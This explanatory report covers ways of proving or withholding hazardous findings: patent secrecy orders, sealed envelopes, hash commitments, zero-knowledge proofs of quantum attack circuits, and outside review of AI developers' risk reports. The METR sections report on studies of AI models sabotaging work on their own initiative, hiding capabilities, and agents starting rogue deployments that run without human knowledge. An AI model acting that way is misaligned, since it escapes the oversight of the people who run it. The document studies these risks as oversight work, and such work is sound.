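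Both episodes ended quickly because the inventors could protest and, in 1987, because the information had already been disclosed. They are a poor guide to the thousands of orders still in force, since the public rarely hears of an order until it ends.

### Japan's published list

Japan has had a similar system since May 2024. The Japan Patent Office checks applications against a published list of 25 technology fields. It has three months to send any that match to the Cabinet Office, which weighs the security risk against the effect on industry. Before imposing secrecy, the government tells the applicant, who can withdraw the application and avoid the order. An order lasts for up to a year, and the government can renew it. The law provides compensation for losses that would normally result from an order.

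An applicant in Japan can therefore look up whether an invention is in a sensitive field before filing. Americans cannot do this reliably, because the latest public list of sensitive categories, from 2009, is redacted. The right to withdraw makes the Japanese system fairer to inventors but less secure, since an applicant who withdraws still knows how to make the invention. It is too early to tell whether Japan will end its orders more readily than the United States does.

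### Objections to the orders

The security case is strongest for the patent document itself. An application has to teach a skilled reader how to make the invention, so publishing one on a weapon gives an adversary instructions that nobody can take back. The government also uses the power sparingly. Even the 356 new orders in 2024 equal about 0.06% of the roughly 600,000 applications it receives each year. Most orders cover work by government laboratories and contractors, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as "the government silencing itself".

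Critics object that the government does not publish its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applies them sensibly. A detailed list would create an attention hazard by showing adversaries which technologies to pursue. That is a good reason to withhold exact thresholds, but not the broad fields, which Japan publishes. The United States has itself released a 1971 edition of its list.

Private inventors received 270 secrecy orders from 2015 to 2024, more than a fifth of all new orders. These raise a harder problem than orders on contractors. A contractor who takes government money can expect secrecy, but a private inventor has not agreed to it and may go to prison for describing their own idea. The Federation of American Scientists calls these orders "constitutionally suspect" because they restrain speech in advance. Defenders can reply that an invention is equally dangerous whoever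 made it.

The courts have not settled whether the Invention Secrecy Act violates inventors' right to free speech. The Damnjanovics argued that it did, but the Air Force had lifted its orders by the time the court ruled, so the court held that the Damnjanovics had no standing to argue this. An inventor whose order is still in force would have a better chance, but the government can end such a lawsuit by lifting the order.

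Asking inventors for evidence of their losses is also fair, since many patents never earn anything. But the secrecy order prevents them from gathering most of that evidence. An agency that expects to pay little has less reason to check whether it still needs the order.

Secrecy also harms people who never learn of the invention. The economist Daniel Gross studied the more than 11,000 secrecy orders the Patent Office issued from 1940 to 1945. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), from a Washington think tank, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940. Most of the orders ended after the war, so the earlier inventions had generally been secret for longer, and fewer people seem to have built on them. An agency renewing an order does not have to consider this harm, and the people who might have used the invention cannot object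 because they do not know it exists.

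## Proving that a sealed finding exists

Inventors under a US secrecy order have to keep quiet about their inventions, but other finders want people to know that they have found something without learning the details. A company may want users to prepare for an attack, or a scientist may want credit for being first. Until the details come out, everyone else has only the finder's word. To support the claim, the finder can leave the text with a trusted body, publish a code computed from the text, or supply a mathematical proof about it.

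### Sealed envelopes

The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes, known as *plis cachetés*, since 1735. Michèle Audin, quoted in Improbable Research's *Science in sealed envelopes, for priority or posterity’s sake, in France* (2017), says that the depositor brings a letter and watches it being sealed with wax, and the Academy then numbers and stores the envelope. Under the Academy's *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), the purpose is to give a discovery a definite date without publishing it. A deposit confers no patent rights. Depositors can ask the Academy to open or return their envelopes. After at least 100 years, the Academy opens the remaining envelopes and can destroy whatever it sees fit.

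People deposited more than 16,000 sealed envelopes with the French Academy of Sciences between 1735 and 1983, according to *Innovations et secrets, les « plis cachetés » de l'Académie des sciences*, a history of the practice. The people who wrote some 7,000 of them included about 800 members of the Academy, 1,500 engineers, 1,400 doctors and 280 craftsmen. The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission* reports that archivists still handle about 50 deposits a year and open old envelopes three times a year.

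A sealed envelope is good evidence of a finding's date because the Academy has no stake in the finding and the author cannot alter the text. Nobody at the Academy reads the letter before sealing it, so the envelope is not evidence that the finding is correct.

The Royal Society in London once held hazardous findings in this way. In 1940 and 1941 Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, two physicists who had escaped from occupied France, were working at Cambridge on how to build a nuclear reactor. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, sent their papers to the Society and asked it to hold them because they were unsuitable for publication in wartime. The Society found them during an audit of its archives in 2007 and opened them. By then engineers had been running reactors for more than 60 years. The papers had apparently become what Ayres and Unkovic call an orphaned deposit, because the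 reason for secrecy had gone and nobody had come back for them.

### Hash commitments

A finder can get much the same effect without an academy. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different code. The finder computes

c = H(m, r)

where H is the hash function, m is the text and r is a long random number, and publishes only c. To open the commitment later, the finder publishes m and r. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with c.

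A commitment has to be hiding and binding. Hiding means that nobody can work out anything useful about m from c. Binding means that the finder cannot come up with a different text and random number that produce the same c.

The random number matters when outsiders might guess the text. Suppose a researcher commits to the sentence "The flaw is in Pinhole" without adding a random number, and the sentence could plausibly name any of 10,000 programs. An attacker can hash all 10,000 versions in less than a second and see which one matches. If the researcher adds a 256-bit random number, the attacker has to try about 10⁷⁷ possibilities for each program, which is infeasible.

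### How Anthropic uses them

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so the company could describe very few of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published 15 hashes of reports and attack files, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They noted that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

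Carlini and colleagues said they relied on preimage resistance, meaning that it is infeasible to work back from a hash to the text. This property provides hiding, but binding depends on a stronger one, collision resistance, meaning that it is infeasible to find any two texts with the same hash. Without collision resistance, a dishonest finder could prepare two documents with the same hash and decide later which one to reveal. Cryptographers believe that SHA-3, the family of hash functions Anthropic used, has both properties.

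Anthropic's public ledger does the same thing on a larger scale, with 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Each hash covers a document with the project's name, the location and description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. Before Anthropic contacts the maintainers, the public sees only the hash and a date. After reporting the flaw to them, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and normally publishes the whole document, so that anyone can check it against the hash.

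Anthropic's list of what these documents contain does not include a random number. This hardly matters for a full report, because nobody could guess a long technical description word for word. But Anthropic leaves a field empty if it lacks the information, and a document with many empty fields would be easier to guess. Adding a random number would take almost no effort.

If a document matches its hash, exactly the same text existed when the hash was first published. Anthropic warns that the ledger's "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger was not updated from 22 May until late August. So if an entry is dated 1 June but first appeared on 26 August, a match proves only that the text existed by 26 August. The French Academy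 dates its envelopes itself, but a company that posts hashes on its own website needs outsiders to save copies to show when the hashes appeared.

The date a hash became public can matter. Garrity counted 18 revealed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In these cases, only a hash published before the patch could show that the finder did not learn of the flaw from the patch.

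A matching hash doesn't prove that the finding is important, or even true. Of the revealed flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated, the model called 91.5% critical or high severity, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The hashes show that Anthropic did not change its model's ratings afterwards, but not whose ratings were right.

A match also does not prove that the finder has revealed everything. A dishonest finder could commit to a hundred guesses and open only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash from the ledger, so outsiders can count the entries it has not opened. In August the ledger had 245 withdrawn entries, more than the 202 marked as fixed. Some withdrawals are harmless, because Anthropic also withdraws and replaces an entry when it edits the details. However, if it withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only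 the hash and the date and cannot tell an edit from a mistake.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

An envelope or a hash shows nothing about the finding itself until someone opens it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the technique behind the identification scheme that the US Army tried to keep secret in 1987, a prover who knows a secret can convince a checker that a statement about it is true without ever revealing it. Such a proof has three properties:

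- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the checker accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of persuading the checker to accept.
- Zero knowledge: the checker learns nothing beyond the fact that the statement is true.

To prove the last property, cryptographers describe a simulator that doesn't know the secret but can rig the exchange in ways a real prover cannot. If the simulator can generate everything the checker would see, the checker could not have learned the secret from the exchange.

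The security company Trail of Bits gives a toy example in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. A program adds two private numbers. The prover enters 2 and 3, then publishes the total, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. The checker can be sure that the private numbers add up to 5, but cannot tell whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

The same approach works for a hazardous finding if a program can test the attack. The prover feeds in the secret attack, and the program reports only whether it works. Researchers had tried this on software flaws that were already public, and in March 2026 Google used it for a new finding.

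### Google's secret circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. A user's private key is a secret number, which the user needs to compute the public key, a point on a curve. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly work back from the point to the number, but a large enough quantum computer could, using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built one, and people who have to replace this cryptography want to know how large it would need to be.

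In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that an attack on the curve used by Bitcoin would take at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory. It would also take at most 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. A second version would take up to 1,450 qubits but at most 70 million gates. The best earlier design with a comparable gate count needed about 200 million gates and more than twice as many qubits.

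The team expected the attack to need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on the kind of hardware Google builds, which is nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. An attacker who did half the work in advance could find a private key about nine minutes after seeing the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so the attacker might be able to redirect a payment before it went through.

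Google's researchers had previously published such designs in full, including the most efficient known attack on RSA, another widely used system. This time they withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer would run. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow Google's example.

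The team argued that defenders need to know what resources an attack would take but not how to carry it out. If defenders think an attack is further off than it is, they will wait too long to replace their cryptography. But detailed designs could help a criminal or a hostile state. Babbush and colleagues compared their decision to an embargo on a software flaw, which can last longer than usual when the flaw is hard to fix. Replacing a currency's cryptography is very hard because its users have to agree on the change and abandoned accounts cannot switch.

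They also had a reason not to announce the numbers without evidence. A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so an alarming estimate could do damage even if it was wrong.

### What the proof covers

The proof covers one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. The attack repeats this step 28 times, which accounts for most of its Toffoli gates. Google proved that it had a circuit for the step with at most 2.7 million of these gates. Each repetition needs about 0.2 million more to look up data, so the total is about 28 × 2.9 million, or 81 million, which is within the announced 90 million. The proof does not cover the estimates of physical qubits and running time, which depend on assumptions about future hardware.

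For the proof, the team wrote a program that takes the secret circuit as private input. The program publishes a hash of the circuit, generates 9,024 test inputs, simulates the circuit on each one, and checks the answers and the number of qubits and gates. Another piece of software then produces a proof that the program ran to the end without finding an error. The hash commits Google to a particular circuit in case it ever publishes one. The hashes in the paper changed between versions, although the circuits did not, because the team switched from hashing a processed form of the circuit to hashing the original file. A finder therefore has to specify exactly what went into a hash.

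Zero knowledge covers only the proof, so the statement being proved can still reveal something about the finding. Babbush and colleagues conceded that their statement revealed two facts about their general approach. They thought neither would surprise an expert, since other recent work had used the same approach.

The proof also has an ironic weakness. Its own security relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge it.

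### How much 9,024 tests can show

The circuit doesn't have to be right every time, because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions are wrong. Google therefore claimed only that its circuit was correct on at least 99% of inputs. If a circuit is wrong on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes 9,024 independent random tests is (1 − p)⁹⁰²⁴.

| Share of inputs on which the circuit is wrong | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests |
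|---|---|
| **1%** | About 4 in 10⁴⁰ |
| **0.1%** | About 1 in 8,000 |
| **0.01%** | About 41% |

A circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would almost never pass the test, but one that was wrong on 0.01% often would. Passing is therefore strong evidence that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, but weak evidence that it is perfect.

The calculation assumes that the prover cannot choose the inputs. If Google had picked them, it could have used only those its circuit handled correctly. The program derives the inputs by hashing the circuit, so any change to the circuit produces a new set.

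A prover whose circuit fails can cheat by making a trivial change to it, getting 9,024 new inputs and trying again in private. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* that adding operations with no effect is enough to get new inputs. Since the gate count is an average over the tests, a prover can also look for a set of inputs that makes the circuit seem to use slightly fewer gates.

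People have used this trick in ECDSA.Fail, an open contest to design better circuits. Long's group ran the contest with the same kind of test, and 19 of 400 accepted changes did little except re-roll the inputs, according to a companion paper, *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026).

A dishonest prover can keep retrying until a faulty circuit passes, but this is practical only if the circuit is rarely wrong. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs would pass after about 8,000 attempts on average. With a million attempts, a prover could expect to pass with an error rate of about 0.15%. An error rate of 1% would take more than 10³⁹ attempts, so the possibility of retrying doesn't undermine Google's claim.

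### A false proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat Google's on every measure. It described a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification software accepted the proof, although no such quantum circuit existed.

The mathematics of the proof system was sound, but the program that tested the circuit had bugs. It accepted some data that it should have checked, which let resource-intensive operations go uncounted and let a supposed quantum circuit include steps that no quantum computer could perform. The false proof correctly showed that the program had run without finding an error, but because of the bugs, this was not evidence of a good circuit. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims.

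Any expert would have been suspicious of a claim of zero gates, but a forger who claimed a believable improvement, say 10% fewer gates, might have gone undetected and caused the sort of alarm that Google wanted to avoid. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs shift the need for trust from the scientists to the software, its compilers and the people who check them.

The company could find the bugs because Google had published and documented its testing program. Opening the testing program to inspection is even more important when the finding itself has to stay secret.

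### Two months of secrecy

On 1 June 2026 André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits with slightly more qubits than Google's and slightly fewer gates. He released the complete designs and code. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), he said he was following the earlier practice of making such results reproducible, and that a full discussion of Google's reasons for secrecy was beyond the paper's scope.

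The ECDSA.Fail contest scored entries by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates. By late July, more than 100 participants, working with AI agents, had cut the score to less than half of Google's. The contest set an easier task, so this comparison overstates their improvement. Long and colleagues also built a version that would work in the full attack, with a score about a third below Google's. It gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency, co-wrote both Google's paper and the contest's.

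| Circuit for one point addition | Published | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google, fewer qubits** | March | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| **Google, fewer gates** | March | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| **Trail of Bits, false proof** | April | 1,164 | 0 |
| **Schrottenloher, fewer qubits** | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| **Schrottenloher, fewer gates** | June | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| **Contest, version for the full attack** | September | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

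Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, was not surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he wrote that he had meant to publish the improvement openly but met objections. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a dangerous quantum computer within years, but put the chance above 10%. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. The proof was a compromise, and the team "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year".

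The circuits were hard to keep secret because quantum circuits for different purposes share many parts. A few months earlier, the team had explained a key technique in a paper on an unrelated algorithm. Anyone who read the team's earlier papers carefully could work out the circuits, as Schrottenloher did. To protect them, Google would also have had to withhold research that had nothing to do with codebreaking.

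Gidney expected such proofs to fail in future even without a clue like that, for three reasons:

- Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He described the contest as a direct result of Google's paper.
- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to help someone find it.
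- A proof identifies the people who know the secret, so a criminal or a government knows whom to threaten.

Revealing that a sealed finding exists can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard and an idea hazard. A zero-knowledge proof makes the idea hazard worse than a bare claim would, because rivals no longer have to wonder whether the finder is mistaken or bluffing. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

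Ivezic (2026), a consultant on quantum security, agreed in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, arguing that the open designs gave defenders figures they could check themselves. Trail of Bits made the more limited criticism that a proof can show a fix is urgent but cannot replace the eventual release of details that comes with a software embargo.

No existing quantum computer could run the circuits, so two months of secrecy neither prevented an attack nor left anyone exposed. The outcome therefore doesn't show that Google was wrong to worry about attackers. To be useful, the secret would have had to last until a quantum computer could run the circuits, or until most users had changed their cryptography. Google's target for changing its own is 2029. The secret was never likely to last that long, because other experts could work it out from published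 papers. Google was right, though, that defenders needed the estimate promptly, and Schrottenloher's work confirmed it.

Some hazardous findings cannot be proved this way because no computer program can test them. The California researchers could have published a hash of their botulinum toxin's gene sequence, but they could not have proved by computation that the toxin resisted the available antitoxins.

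## Outside reviewers who read a developer's unredacted reports

A computer program can check a circuit but not whether an AI company has judged the risks of its own models fairly, because that judgment depends on test results, staff surveys and internal records that people have to interpret. The company may also want to keep this evidence secret. Since 2025 Anthropic has let METR read several of its risk reports in full and publish its assessment of them. METR then also holds the withheld material, and everyone else has to rely on METR's assessment.

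### From draft to published review

In early 2026 METR reviewed a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic argued in the report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe in this way. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* gives the timetable:

1. On 11 February Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report, including the redactions it proposed to make.
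2. The team asked about more than two dozen points, in a shared chat channel and in comments on the draft.
3. On 25 February METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review.
4. Anthropic revised the report and sent METR the new version on 3 March.
5. METR updated its review and submitted it the next day, so that Anthropic could check it for confidential information under their non-disclosure agreement.
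6. METR published the review on 12 March.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant criticisms and six minor ones, which it listed in an appendix. The confidentiality check changed little, though METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, because the two sides were still piloting the process. METR said it wanted companies to have only a right to redact in future.

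A reviewer who reads the full report still has to check that it is accurate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, including that Anthropic was not hiding any important ability of the model. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which researchers read for signs of bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

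METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to test whether their accounts matched. It had interviewed only one when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. This kind of review is therefore good at catching a cooperative company's mistakes, but it would be much less reliable if the company set out to deceive the reviewers.

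### Four criteria for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions in the 2025 pilot, and METR used the same four criteria in March 2026.

| Criterion | What METR asked | What it found in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | What kind of material is missing, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| **Justification** | Are the stated reasons right? | Mostly. Four cuts were for "intellectual property protection", though one of these contained only other commercially sensitive material. The fifth was for public safety, and METR would have added operational security |
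| **Balance** | Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency? | Yes for all five, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| **Materiality** | Do the cuts bear on any of METR's disagreements with the report? | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

In the 2025 pilot, two of the redactions were material to METR's assessment. One removed an estimate of how much Anthropic had increased the effective computing power used for training between an earlier model and Claude Opus 4. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold this information but recommended that it summarise what was missing. The published report then stated that Anthropic had shared the information with METR,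 but did not give the estimate itself.

METR had given a simpler assurance about its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. In reply to a reader, Sato wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions, and listed them: details of a similar checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI.

Only one of the five redactions in March 2026 was about public safety, so the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, which sort material by how dangerous it is, would not have helped Anthropic decide about the other four. METR's criteria cover both kinds of redaction, but METR cannot overrule one and can only say publicly that it disagrees.

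### Evidence left out without a redaction

The criteria apply to passages that a company has blacked out. In May 2026 METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on whether its models could automate research and so lead to a catastrophe. This part had no redactions, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A company can therefore avoid having its decisions to withhold evidence reviewed by leaving the evidence out of the report instead of redacting it.

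In its original review, METR objected that the survey was small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to show this. It also wrote an updated review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, then published both reviews and recommended the original.

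Anthropic said in its public report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

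The public wording was not false, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

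In August 2026 Anthropic also used Claude to check for over-redaction. This is a conflict of interest, because Anthropic trains Claude and the reports are about the risks of Claude models. Claude may help find careless or inconsistent cuts before publication, but it cannot replace an outside reader, who can decide independently what to look for.

### Danger, trade secrets and embarrassment

For an assessment published in November 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised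 if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence and told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

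A company might redact a finding because it is dangerous, commercially valuable, or embarrassing, though companies are unlikely to give embarrassment as a reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the first two as reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive.

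The reason for a redaction affects who should see the missing text. Attackers should not see dangerous details, but a government laboratory or a vetted scientist may need them to prepare a defence. Developers need to keep trade secrets from competitors, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential. If a risk finding is merely embarrassing, the developer has no good reason to withhold it from anyone.

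By this standard, the November redactions were mainly commercial. White's letter to the House of Commons committee was also about competitors, not attackers. White described the effect on outside checking as "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne replied that this reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic could defend the same cuts as a safety measure. Its chief executive had called in September for AI companies to slow down, and releasing information that speeds up rivals would work against that. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the evidence from other developers, but not from a committee that can keep it confidential.

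Avoiding embarrassment does not seem to have been the main motive for the redactions, since Anthropic let METR publish its unflattering main conclusions, but outsiders cannot rule it out for any particular passage. METR also reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa noted that most but not all of the staff on the assessment shared its main judgment. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different estimate.

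That ambiguity supports a broader objection from Cotra (2026), who argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. A financial auditor can approve a company's accounts without publishing every invoice because accountants broadly agree on the rules. AI reviewers are still working out their rules, and other researchers need to see the evidence to help.

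### Four companies in one public report

METR tried different terms in a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start one on a small scale, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

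Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information, and METR then wrote each one a private report. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could use, and could redact them or have METR present them anonymously. METR wrote the public report itself, and the companies had no right to approve the text. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

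The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. METR decided what counted as important. It acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims and that it had not marked each cut, so the statement doesn't guarantee that readers saw everything relevant.

A company could also leave the pilot without a public announcement at any time before it approved the use of its information. This makes it easier for a nervous company to join, but it can bias the result. If METR found a serious problem at three of ten companies and two of those three then withdrew, the public would read about one problem among eight companies and think the industry safer than it was. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies other than the four named ones started the pilot and left.

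The powers that companies have had over METR's publications vary a good deal:

| METR publication | Company's power over it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot sabotage review, October 2025** | Check for confidential information | No changes |
| **Opus 4.6 review, March 2026** | Redact, or veto publication | One criticism reworded |
| **Frontier Risk Report, May 2026** | Approve non-public facts, but not the text | Some supporting details removed |
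| **Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026** | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the edited text |
| **Review on automated research, November 2026** | Redact non-public information | METR described every cut that mattered to its conclusions |
| **Assessment of research speed, November 2026** | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

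Anthropic had the most influence over the wording of the September summary, for which METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement. But the heaviest cuts came in November, when Anthropic could only redact. A veto seriously threatens a reviewer's independence even if the company never uses it, but removing it does not guarantee that readers will see more of the evidence.

### Rules for publication and escalation

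Charnock and colleagues propose firmer terms for embedded assessments, in which reviewers have much the same access as employees. They describe four levels of disclosure, from nothing to a detailed report, and recommend a detailed report at least once a quarter. The report should give the findings and supporting evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed.

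The developer would see the report first and have a narrow right to redact it, but could not cut a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The reviewer would note any material cut. The reviewer could leave out matters clearly beyond the assessment's scope, provided this did not hide a serious safety concern. The developer would then publish a response saying which recommendations it would adopt and how.

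A note that something important is missing warns readers but does not let them judge the evidence. Charnock and colleagues' plan for escalation could help here, because it takes a serious concern to people with more authority over the company. They list four options:

- no formal procedure;
- a senior employee responsible for safety;
- an independent oversight body, such as the board of directors;
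- a government body.

Reviewers would first raise concerns with a senior employee, then take serious or unresolved ones to the oversight body, which could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic and the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI. As the practice matures, they would report particularly serious concerns to the government if the other routes had failed. If the recipients could also read the redacted evidence, they could act on it without making it public. But a company's own board has an interest in protecting the company, so reporting to the government is the most important step when a finding involves possible serious harm to outsiders.

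### Whether the reviewer can speak freely

METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations with them affected the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although customers and governments might have found these useful.

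METR has nevertheless published findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred not to read, including its May finding that the evidence was inadequate and its November finding that a threshold may have been crossed. It took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It therefore depends on Anthropic more for access than for fees, and outside funding cannot remove its need for access.

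Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early discussions with others. Having more reviewers might help, because if one loses access after a harsh report, the others can notice and object. But a company with several reviewers can also favour the gentlest, so it matters who chooses them.

Non-disclosure terms also limit what reviewers can tell readers. METR could publish the questions in its 2025 checklist but not Anthropic's answers. In the March review, it withdrew or softened some criticisms after Anthropic gave private explanations, and readers could see that METR had changed its assessment but not always why. METR defended the confidentiality check in 2025 on the grounds that Anthropic had shared very sensitive material and that both sides understood the purpose was to prevent leaks rather than to approve conclusions.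 The terms still allowed METR to disclose in March that, according to Anthropic's private messages, one of the company's published experiments had methodological problems.

A reviewer can also lose the material to attackers or be ordered by a court to hand it over. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court that ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest that reviewers agree in advance to warn the developer of any such demand, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court for confidential treatment.

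Developers have no general legal duty to publish what an embedded reviewer finds, though Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. While the assessments remain voluntary, a company that opens its records risks bad publicity and lawsuits that it could avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could discourage the more responsible developers, but they argue that a company can also improve its reputation by accepting scrutiny and showing how it fixes problems. They add that some of the risk is unavoidable because the assessments are meant to find problems.

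The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to host embedded reviewers, so quietly abandoning the idea would now be awkward. A fixed publication schedule would make it harder still, because everyone could see when, say, a quarterly report was missing, even if the company never explained why.

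## Governments as holders of AI test results

METR can publish what it learns inside a company only on terms the company accepts. A government testing centre depends less on the companies, but it has its own reasons to withhold findings and can classify them. In 2026 the US government went from publishing a few of its test results to setting up classified tests, and then refused to release the rules under which companies submit their models.

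### More than 40 evaluations, about five of them public

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. Under voluntary agreements, AI companies let it test models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, so it can learn what ordinary users cannot. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some on leading models that were still unreleased.

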